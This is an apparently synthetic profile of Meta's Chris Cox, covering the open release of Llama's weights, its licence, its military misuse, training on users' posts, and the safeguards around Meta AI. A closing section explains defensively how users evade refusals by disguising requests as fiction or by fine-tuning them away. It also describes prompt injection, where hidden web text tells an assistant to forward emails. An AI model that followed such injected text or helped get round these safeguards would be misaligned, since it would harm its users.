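# Chris Cox of Meta on releasing Llama openly and on generative AI safeguards

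## Who Chris Cox is and what he ran at Meta

Chris Cox is the chief product officer of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads. From February 2023 until June 2025, he also oversaw the group that built the later versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and Meta AI, the Llama-based assistant inside most of those apps. Language models generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Meta let outsiders download Llama and run it on their own machines, while OpenAI and Google kept their strongest models on company servers. Cox was among the executives who publicly defended Meta's approach, which became one of the main subjects of dispute in AI policy. He was also in charge of the apps through which Meta offered chatbots to hundreds of millions of people.

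### From Stanford to News Feed

At Stanford, Cox earned a degree in symbolic systems, which combines artificial intelligence with cognitive science. He graduated in 2004 and began graduate work in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook’s Chris Cox* (2012). He dropped out in 2005 to join Facebook, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Chris Cox*.

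In a March 2025 investor interview, transcribed as *Meta at Morgan Stanley Conference* (2025), Cox also said he was in the Stanford AI Lab when Sebastian Thrun's team built the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles held by the Pentagon's research agency. He did not describe his own part in the work. He said everyone around him had expected self-driving cars within three to five years, but they took much longer because rare situations on the road are so hard to handle. He expected AI to follow a similar course, with some abilities arriving very fast and the subtler, more human parts of intelligence taking much longer.

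Cox was Facebook's thirteenth software engineer, according to *Chris Cox*, his official Meta biography. He worked on the first version of News Feed, which gathers other people's posts into a single stream. Andrew Bosworth, now Meta's chief technology officer, recalled in Semafor's *Meta’s CTO on how the generative AI craze has spurred the company* (2023) that he wrote the system that ranked the posts, using rules of thumb, while Cox designed what people saw. Bosworth thinks the ranking system was probably the first AI that Facebook shipped. The young company ran on free software (Linux, Apache, MySQL, PHP), and Cox cited these examples in both of his long interviews about Llama.

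He later served as director of human resources, then became vice president of product in 2008 and chief product officer in 2014. By early 2019 he managed the heads of all the main apps. Javier Olivan ran the services the apps shared, including safety and integrity, growth, and advertising. So Cox did not always have authority over the teams responsible for the safety and integrity of the products he oversaw.

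Cox left Facebook in March 2019, just after Zuckerberg had turned the company towards private, encrypted messaging. In his farewell post, quoted in part in Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg’s top lieutenant Chris Cox is leaving Facebook*, he wrote of "turning a new page in our product direction". Zuckerberg (2019) wrote in *A Note From Mark Zuckerberg* that Cox had talked for a few years about doing something else, and had stayed after 2016 to help repair the products' effects on society. Cox could also have left in protest at the new direction. He spent the next year on climate projects, according to an older Meta biography.

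Cox returned to Facebook in June 2020. In a post quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Vet Chris Cox Back As Chief Product Officer* (2020), he cited the pandemic, the economic crisis and "a reckoning of racial injustice", and wrote that Facebook's products had never mattered more. Heath's *The People With the Power at Facebook After Chris Cox’s Return* showed that he was again reporting to Zuckerberg and running the four main apps.

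### The generative AI group

Cox did not oversee the making of the first Llama. FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research team, built it. Meta had moved FAIR into Reality Labs, the headset and glasses division run by Bosworth, in a June 2022 reorganisation (Meta, 2022).

Meta released the model on Friday 24 February 2023. The following Monday, three months after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, Zuckerberg announced "a new top-level product group" for generative AI, which makes text, images or video. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, a vice president who had spent 16 years at Apple, would lead the group under Cox. Barinka (2023), in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars*, also placed the group under Cox and added that it would bring together dozens of employees from teams across the company. Barinka took the choice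 of Cox as a sign that Meta wanted the technology in all its products. Zuckerberg planned to start with creative tools and move on to "AI personas", with chat in WhatsApp and Messenger among the first experiments.

By April 2023, Bosworth was saying that he, Zuckerberg and Cox spent "most" of their time on the new AI team (Fortune, 2023). Al-Dahle's team developed Llama 2 and the celebrity chatbots that Meta launched in September 2023, according to Kahn (2024) in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*. Two years into the job, Cox told the Morgan Stanley audience that building out the GenAI team took almost all of his time.

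His remit grew again in January 2024, when FAIR moved from Bosworth's organisation to his. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, now reported to Cox. Kahn described this as a merger of two divisions, but Zuckerberg told Heath, in *Inside Meta’s big AI reorg*, that the company was bringing its two main research labs "adjacent" to each other and that he did not expect the change to feel very different. Zuckerberg's description fits what came after, since FAIR was still a separate unit when Cox split the AI organisation into two teams in May 2025.

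Heath also obtained Cox's note to employees about the move. In it Cox called Llama "the primary launch vehicle for progress towards AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the mental work a person can. He also promised to streamline the process for getting new research through legal, policy and brand questions "in an increasingly scrutinized space". From then on, Cox was responsible for the researchers as well as for putting AI into the apps.

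Zuckerberg made the largest decisions himself. He announced the GenAI group, and Heath describes the transfer of FAIR as his decision, although Zuckerberg said Bosworth had suggested it. He also told the public how many chips Meta would buy. The same month, he said the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly", as PYMNTS's *Meta Pivots AI Focus to Product-Level Progress in Latest Restructuring* reported. In June 2025, Zuckerberg moved the AI teams from Cox to a new division.

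None of these accounts names the person who first approved the release of Llama's weights. Bosworth told Semafor that Meta holds some work back because of safety or the data behind it, which suggests that the company judged releases case by case. Because Zuckerberg was so publicly attached to the policy, Cox looks more like a senior executive who defended it and managed the teams that carried it out than the person who devised it.

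### Weights, and what it means to release them

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The program turns a text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with real text and adjusting each weight a little to make the next prediction slightly better. The weights hold nearly everything a model can do and most of its learned good behaviour, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

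The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers can shrink the file by quantization, or storing each number less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the same model takes up about 35 gigabytes. In May 2024, Cox said outside developers were, among other things, quantizing Llama 3 so that it might run on a watch or a pair of glasses.

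With a hosted model, the weights stay on the maker's servers. Customers send in text, usually through a programming interface (API), and get text back. The maker can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, close accounts, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. After an open-weight release, the maker can publish a better version but can do none of these things to other people's copies. Anyone who has the file can run it in private and train it further (fine-tuning), either to make it better at law or medicine or to remove its refusals.

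For many businesses, that independence is the appeal. Joe Spisak, who led Llama's product work at Meta, advised founders to choose open models because "ultimately you want control", in Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*. He acknowledged that a company running its own model needs engineers who know how to operate and tune one.

Meta published Llama's weights and also ran the model on its own servers to power its assistant, Meta AI. A filter that Meta adds to the assistant therefore protects the assistant's users, but not people running downloaded copies of Llama.

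Meta usually calls Llama "open source". Cox has used that term and "open weights" interchangeably, but they mean different things. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open source, requires a licence that lets anyone use the software for any purpose. Llama's licence does not meet that definition, because it restricts both who can use the model and what they can use it for. Since Llama 2, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release has needed separate permission from Meta. Bosworth put the number of such companies at somewhere between half a dozen and a dozen, and defended the rule as a guard against free riders. The licence also forbids a list of uses. In 2024 Cox cited those terms as a safeguard and said they gave Meta some legal recourse against misuse.

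In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a further definition for AI. It requires a developer to release the weights, the training code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta has not released the required code and data information for Llama, and Fortune (2024) noted in December that the model does not meet the definition.

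### The Llama releases

The sizes below count weights, which the field also calls parameters.

| Release | Sizes | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 24 February 2023 | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | Research only, no commercial use; Meta approved applicants one by one |
| Llama 2, 18 July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Free download and commercial use, with the 700-million-user limit and a list of forbidden uses; no using its output to improve other language models |
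| Llama 3, 18 April 2024 | 8 and 70 billion | Much as for Llama 2 |
| Llama 3.1, 23 July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | Developers may now use its output to improve other models, if they put "Llama" in the new model's name |
| Llama 3.2, 25 September 2024 | 1 and 3 billion for text; 11 and 90 billion for text and images | As for 3.1, but no licence to the image models for people and companies based in the European Union |
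| Llama 3.3, 6 December 2024 | 70 billion | As for 3.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, 5 April 2025 | 109 and 400 billion | As for 3.2, with the same European exclusion |

Both Llama 4 models are "mixtures of experts", meaning they use only a fraction of their weights, about 17 billion, on each piece of text. They therefore need less computing power than their size suggests, though a user still has to store the whole file.

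The first row also shows that Barinka's February 2023 report, not Axios's, had LLaMA's terms right. Barinka wrote that Meta planned to make the model available to researchers, while Axios wrote that Meta had released it under an open source licence. But copies leaked online within about a week, and the restriction soon meant little in practice. In July 2023, when the GenAI group was already under Cox, Meta first released a Llama model that any business could use.

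### Where Cox's words come from

Most of what Cox has said about Llama in any depth comes from two interviews. Tom Giles and Sarah Frier questioned him on stage at Bloomberg's technology conference in San Francisco on 9 May 2024, three weeks after the release of Llama 3; the transcript is *Meta's Cox on Building AI Into the Product Suite* (2024). The Morgan Stanley interview followed on 5 March 2025, a month before Llama 4, so neither interview covers his view of that model's reception.

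Both transcripts were made by machine and contain errors. The Morgan Stanley text has "NetAI" for Meta AI, "LAMA" for Llama and "02/2005" for the year 2005, but errors like these are easy to recognize. The Bloomberg text is harder to trust, because some passages seem to be missing and because it is unreliable where Cox comes closest to conceding something to his critics. A profile printed above the transcript quotes him making a concession about policy, that as investment in AI rises, "there just needs to be more scrutiny on open source". At the matching place in the transcript he says only that "there are arguments there", which barely commits him to anything.

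A recording would settle what Cox said. Bloomberg put its interview on YouTube, and Meta (2025) promised an audio replay of the other. Without checking the recordings, one can safely report the gist of a long answer, especially where Cox made the same argument both times, but not a single striking phrase.

His written words are fewer and firmer. Apart from the posts of 2019 and 2020, they are mainly memos that reporters obtained, such as the January 2024 note on FAIR and the memo on the May 2025 split. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) quoted a single sentence from the second. Cox wrote these memos for his own staff when he was trying to win support for a reorganisation, and the public has seen only the parts that reporters chose to print. Meta's official biography also needs some care, because it still lists the Generative AI and AI Research organisations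 under Cox. In the memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, however, Zuckerberg placed the company's foundation-model, product and FAIR teams in the new division.

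## Cox's case for open weights, and the objections

At Bloomberg's conference in May 2024, an interviewer told Cox that Chinese state media were reporting wide use of Llama among the country's startups. The interviewer asked how wide that use was and whether Meta needed guardrails against harmful use. Cox gave no estimate. He agreed that the race between China and the West mattered a great deal, then gave most of his public arguments for open weights.

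In the transcript, *Meta’s Cox on Building AI Into the Product Suite*, Cox began with Meta's controls. He said the company had consulted advisers on national security, cybersecurity and public health, and that Llama's licence contained terms against misuse that gave it "some legal recourse". He acknowledged arguments for caution as models approached the frontier of capability, but wanted people to remember the benefits of open source. Facebook, Google and much of Silicon Valley had started on free software because they could not afford commercial software, he said, and China had had access to the same free software. Meta had also worked with an open medical database on a tool that helps doctors make decisions in local languages, and Cox said nobody gets that "if you're charging for a model". He called for a disciplined historical study of whom open source had benefited, and added that he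 was not "a complete zealot" about it.

At Morgan Stanley's conference in March 2025, the interviewer asked how Meta benefited from giving Llama away. Cox's main answer was that it helped with recruiting. He said in *Meta at Morgan Stanley Conference* that many of the best researchers and engineers want to work in the open and believe it is the right way to build AI for reasons of safety, geopolitics and auditability (how well outsiders can inspect a system). This claim is about what potential recruits believe, so it could be true even if they are wrong. He also said that outside developers' work flows back to Meta, as it did with Linux, including new techniques and more efficient use of chips.

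GZERO Media also thought openness could help Meta hire, especially from universities, where researchers normally publish their work. The NZ Herald pointed to a motive Cox left out. Unlike Microsoft and Google, Meta has no large cloud business through which to sell AI, so it stood to gain more from having other companies build on Llama, much as Google gained influence over the phone industry through Android. These motives don't count against releasing the weights, but they gave Meta reason to do so whether or not anyone else benefited, so the public-interest part of Cox's case needs separate evidence.

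### Is Llama like Linux?

The comparison is strongest on cost and independence. Startups that download Llama avoid the expense of training their own model, and hospitals can keep patient records on their own machines. Meta made this point about medical models in a March 2024 filing with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was preparing a report on open weights for President Biden.

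Cox's example of the doctors fits here too, though not quite for the reason he gave. Having the weights lets the doctors adapt the model to their own languages and keep their data at home. A company can offer a model for free without releasing its weights, as Meta does with Meta AI, which runs on Meta's servers.

The comparison with Linux is much weaker on security. Programmers can read Linux's code, and when someone finds a flaw, the maintainers publish a patch. Administrators have good reason to install it because the flaw endangers their own machines. Nobody can spot a fault by reading through billions of weights, and Meta acknowledged in its filing that the developer of an open model can't issue patches as a software maker does. Even if it could, a swindler who uses Llama to write scam messages would have no reason to install a safer version, because he isn't the person at risk. So outside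 scrutiny can improve the next version of Llama, but it doesn't fix the copies people already have.

Meta's own examples have the same problem. It cited Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown as security flaws that the open source community had identified and addressed. All four threatened the people running the affected machines, who wanted them fixed, and Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in processors, not software. Meta's other precedent, encryption, is closer. The US once restricted exports of strong encryption in web browsers and later rolled back many of the restrictions, although criminals and hostile states can use encryption too. But encryption only hides information, while NTIA was concerned with models that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks. We can't learn from the history of Linux or PHP what happens when people give that kind of help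 away. Cox himself said that the historical analysis still needed to be done.

Open weights help researchers audit a model. They can test it without its maker watching, study its inner workings and repeat one another's experiments. But they can't check what Llama was trained on, because Meta does not release the data. Meta told NTIA that developers should share training data less routinely, partly to protect privacy.

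There is also decent evidence that outsiders improve Llama. Meta told NTIA that it had tracked dozens of bugs, requests and improvements from developers since releasing Llama 2, and had changed the next generation as a result. At LlamaCon, Meta's developer conference in April 2025, Cox said that thousands of developers were making tens of thousands of derivative models, according to *Agents, Access, and Advantage* (2025), an account by a guest from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Nvidia's improved version of Llama 3.1 outperformed R1, a model twice its size from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to the same account. It is harder to tell how much of this work ended up in Meta's own later models.

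### What the download figures measure

Cox's preferred evidence of Llama's popularity was its download count. At Morgan Stanley he put it at over 800 million, "which means a million a day". Meta and its executives gave four totals within about five months, from which the daily averages between them can be calculated.

| Date | Total downloads | Average per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
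| December 2024 | 650 million | |
| 5 March 2025 | Over 800 million | About 1.6 to 2.3 million, depending on the day in December |
| 18 March 2025 | 1 billion | Up to 15.4 million |
| 29 April 2025 | 1.2 billion | About 4.8 million |

"A million a day" is accurate only as an average since Llama's first release. That was 740 days before Cox spoke, and 800 million divided by 740 is about 1.1 million. By 2025 the pace was several times higher.

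Cox was probably using an old figure, since downloads are unlikely to have risen by up to 200 million in the 13 days after his interview. If they rose evenly between December and 18 March, the total was already around 950 million when he spoke, which is consistent with "over 800 million". Meta may also have changed what it counted.

A download is one transfer of a file. A developer who tries three sizes of Llama makes at least three downloads, and an automated system that fetches the model each time it starts up can make thousands. On the other hand, a single copy on a company's servers can serve millions of customers, and people who use Llama through a cloud service need not download anything. Cox pointed out that these were downloads of a language model's weights, not of consumer software. He meant this to make the number more impressive, but it is also why 800 million downloads does not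 mean 800 million users, or even that many developers.

The totals show that developers wanted Llama and that its weights are now on so many machines that no one could take them back. They don't measure how much good or harm people did with the weights, which depends on who has a copy and what they do with it.

### What a licence can do

Cox relied largely on the licence to answer concerns about misuse. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), which compares the two texts, shows that the version in force when he spoke required users to obey trade laws and Meta's list of forbidden uses. That list, the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, prohibits crime, malware, fraud, disinformation, weapons development, espionage, all military use, and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law, among other things. Users must also tell their own customers about any known dangers of the systems they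 build, and Meta provides an email address for reporting violations.

If someone breaks these rules, Meta first has to find out, which is difficult because a downloaded model sends Meta no record of its use. Meta then has to identify the user before it can end their licence. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement*, published later in 2024, a user whose licence ends must delete the model and stop using it. If the user refuses, Meta can go to court, and the agreement gives the courts of California exclusive jurisdiction.

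This is a serious threat to a company with American customers or assets, but almost none to an anonymous scammer or a foreign military laboratory. Cox was therefore right that Meta had some legal recourse. However, if the transcript is accurate, he also said that the terms "prevent" misuse, which was too strong.

Kevin Klyman, a researcher at Stanford, had come to a similar view a month before the interview. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), he called enforceability a major limitation of these policies, especially for developers of open models, and noted that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced theirs. He still thought the policies were worth having, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow clear rules even if nobody enforces them. This seems right, but it means the licence has the most effect on the people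 least likely to do serious harm.

Meta's guidance also relied on users' goodwill. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) found that the guide Meta published with Llama 2 placed "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers" and was frustratingly unspecific about what they should do. By Llama 4, Meta had added a ban on removing the model's safety measures, according to the copy of the terms at ScanCode LicenseDB, but the people the ban targets are the most willing to ignore it.

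Cox did not name the advisers or describe what they had recommended, so it is hard to give their involvement much weight. Meta did tell NTIA that it had hired outside specialists to help test for chemical and biological risks. It also cited the support of more than 100 experts, academics and policymakers for the release of Llama 2. The list that Meta published in July 2023 includes many professors, but also executives from Nvidia, Qualcomm and other companies that stood to gain, and seven people from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, including Marc Andreessen, who sat on Meta's board.

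### Llama and the Chinese military

Six months after the Bloomberg interview, Reuters gave a concrete answer to the question about China. Its story, which Dawn ran as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), described a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which were under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. Two researchers at a state aviation company with military ties had used Llama 2 in work on jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare, and another paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing".

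Meta answered that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. A spokesperson added that the alleged role of a single, outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the US. Pineau, head of FAIR, noted that the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of pieces of text used to train most models.

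Pineau's comparison is misleading. The researchers did not need trillions of pieces of text because Meta had already done that training, and adapting a finished model takes far less data, which is why people value open weights. But there is little evidence that ChatBIT was any good. The researchers reported that it beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or disclose whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities.

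So the case shows that the licence failed to stop military use, but not whether that use mattered. Meta had already told NTIA in March that hostile states would probably use widely available weights, along with closed models, to pursue their goals.

Meyer (2024) reported in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that, within days of the Reuters story, Meta was making Llama available to the American military. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, cited the change as an example of Western companies appearing to set aside their ethical principles. The Llama 4 terms kept the general ban on military use, so American agencies were an exception to it. Oddly, the US government needed Meta's permission, although the Chinese researchers had already gone ahead without it.

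### Releases that nobody can undo

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had raised a more basic objection in June 2023, after copies of the first Llama leaked. In their U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Zuckerberg, they granted that open models help research, expose weaknesses and keep a few large companies from dominating the field. But they argued that the maker of a hosted model can respond to abuse, whereas a released model "will always be available to bad actors". They accused Meta of failing to do any meaningful risk assessment and asked whether it had considered offering access through an API instead.

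Some of the senators' evidence was weak. Llama would write a note pretending to be someone's son and begging for money, and ChatGPT would not, but anyone can write such a note. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Still, Meta has never had a good answer to the objection that releasing weights is permanent. When NTIA asked whether a developer could regain control of released weights, Meta replied that it knew of no technical method that would stop determined, capable and well-resourced actors from getting around it.

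Meta's better argument was about marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools, including closed models. Criminals sent convincing phishing emails long before language models existed, so a model that writes them may add little. Hosted closed models aren't perfectly safe either, since thieves can steal their weights and users can get around their safeguards.

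Deciding what to compare a release with is difficult. Cox told Bloomberg that Meta was "the primary distributor of open source models". If so, much of what people could already do with open models in 2024 was due to Meta. Even if each new Llama might add only a little to the risk of the one before, the whole series could add a lot.

Because release is permanent, wrongly releasing a model is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding one. A company that wrongly keeps a model closed can still release it a year later, losing only that year's benefits. Meta partly accepted this. It told NTIA that not every model should be open, that it might make sense to show very advanced ones to researchers first, and that it had withheld its Audiobox model because people could use it to imitate voices. It added that releasing an expensive model might not make business sense. So when Cox spoke two months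 later about not being a zealot, he was stating the company's position, not making a personal retreat.

NTIA received 332 comments and published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It concluded that the evidence did not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. This was a good result for Meta, which had asked for as few limits as possible. But NTIA also confirmed much of what the critics feared: developers can't take back released weights, use restrictions can be hard to enforce, and hostile users can remove a model's safeguards and pass on the altered version.

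NTIA acknowledged a weakness in its plan, which was that evidence of a serious danger might arrive only after someone had built or released a model that posed it. The government could then restrict the next model, but not that one. Waiting for evidence is reasonable only if developers test their models well enough to find such dangers before release.

### After DeepSeek

Meta had warned NTIA that if the US limited its own open models, models from other countries would take their place. In 2024 this was mostly a prediction. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by May the AEI writer was arguing that poorer countries should build on American open models to avoid depending on Chinese ones.

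By August 2026 Zuckerberg had made this the centre of Meta's case. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Zuckerberg had published a 6,500-word essay on American open-source AI alongside a family of small open models, Muse Glimmer. Meta also said it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, after a period of keeping its leading model closed. Nolan described the open models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot as uncomfortably close to the American frontier.

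This makes Cox's case stronger now than when he made it. If a Chinese laboratory can download a Chinese model as good as Llama, withholding Llama from it achieves very little, and the same is true of a scammer anywhere else. But the argument covers only what the available open models can already do. An American model well ahead of them would still give the people who downloaded it new capabilities, both useful and harmful, and Meta could not take it back. Cox conceded in 2024 that "there are arguments" about such models near the frontier.

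## Safeguards in Meta's assistant, its characters and released Llama models

Unlike downloaded copies of Llama, Meta AI and the AI characters stayed under Meta's control. In his interviews, Cox talked about them mostly as products and occasionally as risks.

### From celebrity chatbots to a free assistant

Meta launched Meta AI and 28 characters in the US in September 2023, some played by celebrities such as Snoop Dogg, Tom Brady and Naomi Osaka. Cox explained the idea on 17 October at WSJ Tech Live, a conference in California. Meta wanted people to connect with chatbots as well as with friends, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Tech Live 2023* (2023). The Wall Street Journal's *Q&A with Chris Cox on Meta's plans to incorporate generative AI* (2023) includes the example of Snoop Dogg as a dungeon master, the person who runs a Dungeons & Dragons game. Cox also had a more conventional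 pitch for companies, saying "There's a huge demand from business for better tools," according to PYMNTS's *Meta Says Advertisers Want Better AI Chatbots*.

At the same launch, Meta announced AI Studio, a platform for building chatbots that would include a version for people who can't code, Digiday reported. Meta opened it to the American public in July 2024, and users began making their own characters. This made safety harder, because a company can test 28 characters one by one but not every character its users invent.

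In *Meta at Morgan Stanley Conference*, from March 2025, Cox described the more ambitious goal of a freely available assistant that knows what its users care about, how well they read and which sources matter to them, and that keeps up a conversation with them "over the span of years". He said Meta AI had 700 million monthly users, who most commonly reached it through WhatsApp. Because Meta had put the assistant inside apps that people already used, that number indicates its reach but is weak evidence of how much anyone relied on it.

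Cox's favourite example was his ten-year-old son. On the drive to school, Cox would open Meta AI in voice mode and let him ask it anything. They started with the news and how Congress works, but the boy grew excited when he told it he was a level-four druid in Dungeons & Dragons and it asked which subclass he had chosen. This suggested to Cox that people would value long conversations about the niche subjects they love.

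He also thought Meta would learn what the assistant was for by watching people use it. Usage in India had jumped on Valentine's Day because people discovered they could put themselves into AI-generated cards, and they kept using the tool afterwards. This is a sensible way to find good uses, but it works less well for harmful ones because someone has to suffer the harm first.

Cox told the Morgan Stanley audience that the priority was to "make the product work for everyone", not to have conversations that Meta could profit from. He thought the most obvious source of income was business messaging, in which an AI answers customers on a company's behalf in WhatsApp or Messenger. Meta was already testing this. He didn't rule out earning money from personal conversations later. Meta had told a senator in 2023 that it might use people's chats with its AI to personalise advertisements.

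### Whose posts trained the models

At the Bloomberg conference in May 2024, Cox said Meta's advantage in data was the public images and text on Facebook and Instagram. "We don't train on private stuff", he said, or on things people share with their friends. The machine transcript lacks this statement, but Bloomberg posted it the same day, according to PetaPixel's *Meta is Using Your Instagram Photos* (2024).

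Meta had disclosed the practice eight months earlier, in *Privacy Matters* (2023), and Zuckerberg had told investors about it in February 2024. Popular Science's *Angry Instagram posts won't stop Meta AI from using your content* still treated Cox's remark as the first admission, which suggests few people had noticed the earlier ones. By the following month, more than 130,000 Instagram users had reshared a protest.

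Photographers had the most to lose because they need public accounts to find work and so could not easily keep their pictures private. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers, a British trade body, told PetaPixel that image generators were competing with the people whose pictures had trained them. She wanted companies to disclose which photographs they used, ask permission and pay. In June, dozens of photographers, journalists and curators signed an open letter asking Meta to leave documentary photography out of its AI. The organiser, Daniel Etter, said many photojournalists had died covering the events in such pictures, according to PetaPixel's *Photojournalists Sign Open Letter Urging Meta Not to Use Their Photos* (2024).

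In *Meta’s Cox on Building AI Into the Product Suite*, Cox's own test was "transparency around which data are being used" and "control". As an example of control, he said Meta honoured "no AI" tags and robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated programs what not to copy. This helps a newspaper with its own website but not a photographer on Instagram, because Meta owns Instagram.

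Four months later, Meta did badly on both counts. Its global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, first denied to Australian senators that the company had trained on Australians' posts going back to 2007, but under further questioning she agreed that it had used every public post by adults (Lazzaro, 2024, *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it*). Those posts included photographs of children. Australians could not opt out, and making an account private did not undo past training. Claybaugh said Europeans could opt out because of Europe's privacy laws.

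The choice still depends on where a user lives. Meta paused its plans in Britain and the EU in June 2024, then announced in September that it would go ahead in Britain with notices and an objection form, according to Which?'s *Facebook and Instagram plans to use UK posts to train AI models*. Training on EU users' posts began in May 2025. The Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains that users there can object at any time without giving a reason, but that an objection only covers future training, because nobody can yet remove a post's influence from a finished model. If Meta releases such a model's weights, an objection has even less effect, since Meta can't recall the copies.

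The Hamburg authority also said that users could not object to Meta training on their chats with its AI, although Meta promised in a version of its objection form to respect objections to that too. Americans can now submit a request, but Meta decides case by case and does not guarantee approval, according to Martisiute, in *How to Opt Out of Meta AI Training*. (Martisiute works for DeleteMe, which sells privacy services.)

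In July 2026, a year after Cox lost the AI teams, Meta let people generate images of any adult who had a public Instagram account. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta did not notify the people concerned. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* reported that Meta withdrew the feature within days, after protests from users and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Cox's line between public and private had the same weakness in 2024, because people who let others see a picture haven't thereby agreed to everything a company might do with it.

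### One harmful request, two routes

Suppose a man asks Meta AI how to get into his ex-girlfriend's email account. A hosted assistant can stop such a request at several points. The first is an input filter, usually a smaller separate model, which can block his message before the main model answers.

If the message gets through, the main model may refuse. Its trainers have shown it many examples of good answers and refusals, and adjusted its weights until a refusal became the most likely reply to such a request. But the user can try again with a disguised request, perhaps by asking for a scene in a novel where a character breaks into someone's account. An output filter then checks the answer and may detect working instructions even inside a story.

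If he gets his instructions anyway, Meta still has his account and a record of his messages. It can suspend him, add his trick to the examples it trains on and update the assistant for everyone. Meta (2023) described much of this system to Senator Edward Markey: safety training, a filter on responses, buttons for reporting bad answers and a gradual rollout, so that it could fix problems before more people had access. According to Fortune (2026), Meta AI has since moved from Llama to a newer model, Muse Spark. Meta can still put the same layers around any model it hosts.

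A downloaded copy of Llama comes with only one safeguard, its trained refusals, and anyone who has the model's weights can remove them. An app that a company builds on Llama falls between Meta's assistant and a downloaded copy, because the company can add its own filters and close its customers' accounts.

| Layer | Meta AI | A company's app built on Llama | A private copy of Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
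| Input filter | Meta can run one | Only if the company adds one | Only if the user adds one |
| Trained refusal | Present | Present unless the company removes it | Present until the user removes it |
| Output filter | Meta runs one | Only if the company adds one | Only if the user adds one |
| Account action | Meta can close the account | The company can, but Meta can't | Nobody can |
| Later updates | Reach everyone at once | When the company installs them | If the user wants them |

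### The filters Meta gives away

Meta publishes free tools so that developers can rebuild some of the missing layers. Llama Guard 3, a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta fine-tuned for moderation, checks both users' messages and the model's answers for harmful content in eight languages. Prompt Guard checks only the model's input, which it classifies as harmless, a jailbreak or an injection. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get the model to break its rules, while an injection is an instruction hidden in third-party material, such as text on a web page instructing an assistant to forward its owner's emails.

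In April 2025 Meta announced new versions of both tools along with LlamaFirewall, according to The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant app and Llama API platform*. LlamaFirewall is for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It combines Prompt Guard with checks for whether the agent has strayed from its user's task or written insecure code.

These tools mostly help developers who want safeguards. Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall help a developer keep outsiders from hijacking an app. Llama Guard can stop an app's customers from getting harmful answers, but the man in the example above would not install it.

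Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) calls Llama Guard 3 "high-performance" but gives no error rates for it or for Prompt Guard. Even small error rates matter when a filter checks many messages. Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million messages, it stops 950 harmful ones and misses 50. It also blocks 9,990 harmless messages, more than ten for every harmful one it stops. If users complain about this, a company will be tempted to loosen the filter, which would let more harmful messages through.

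### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

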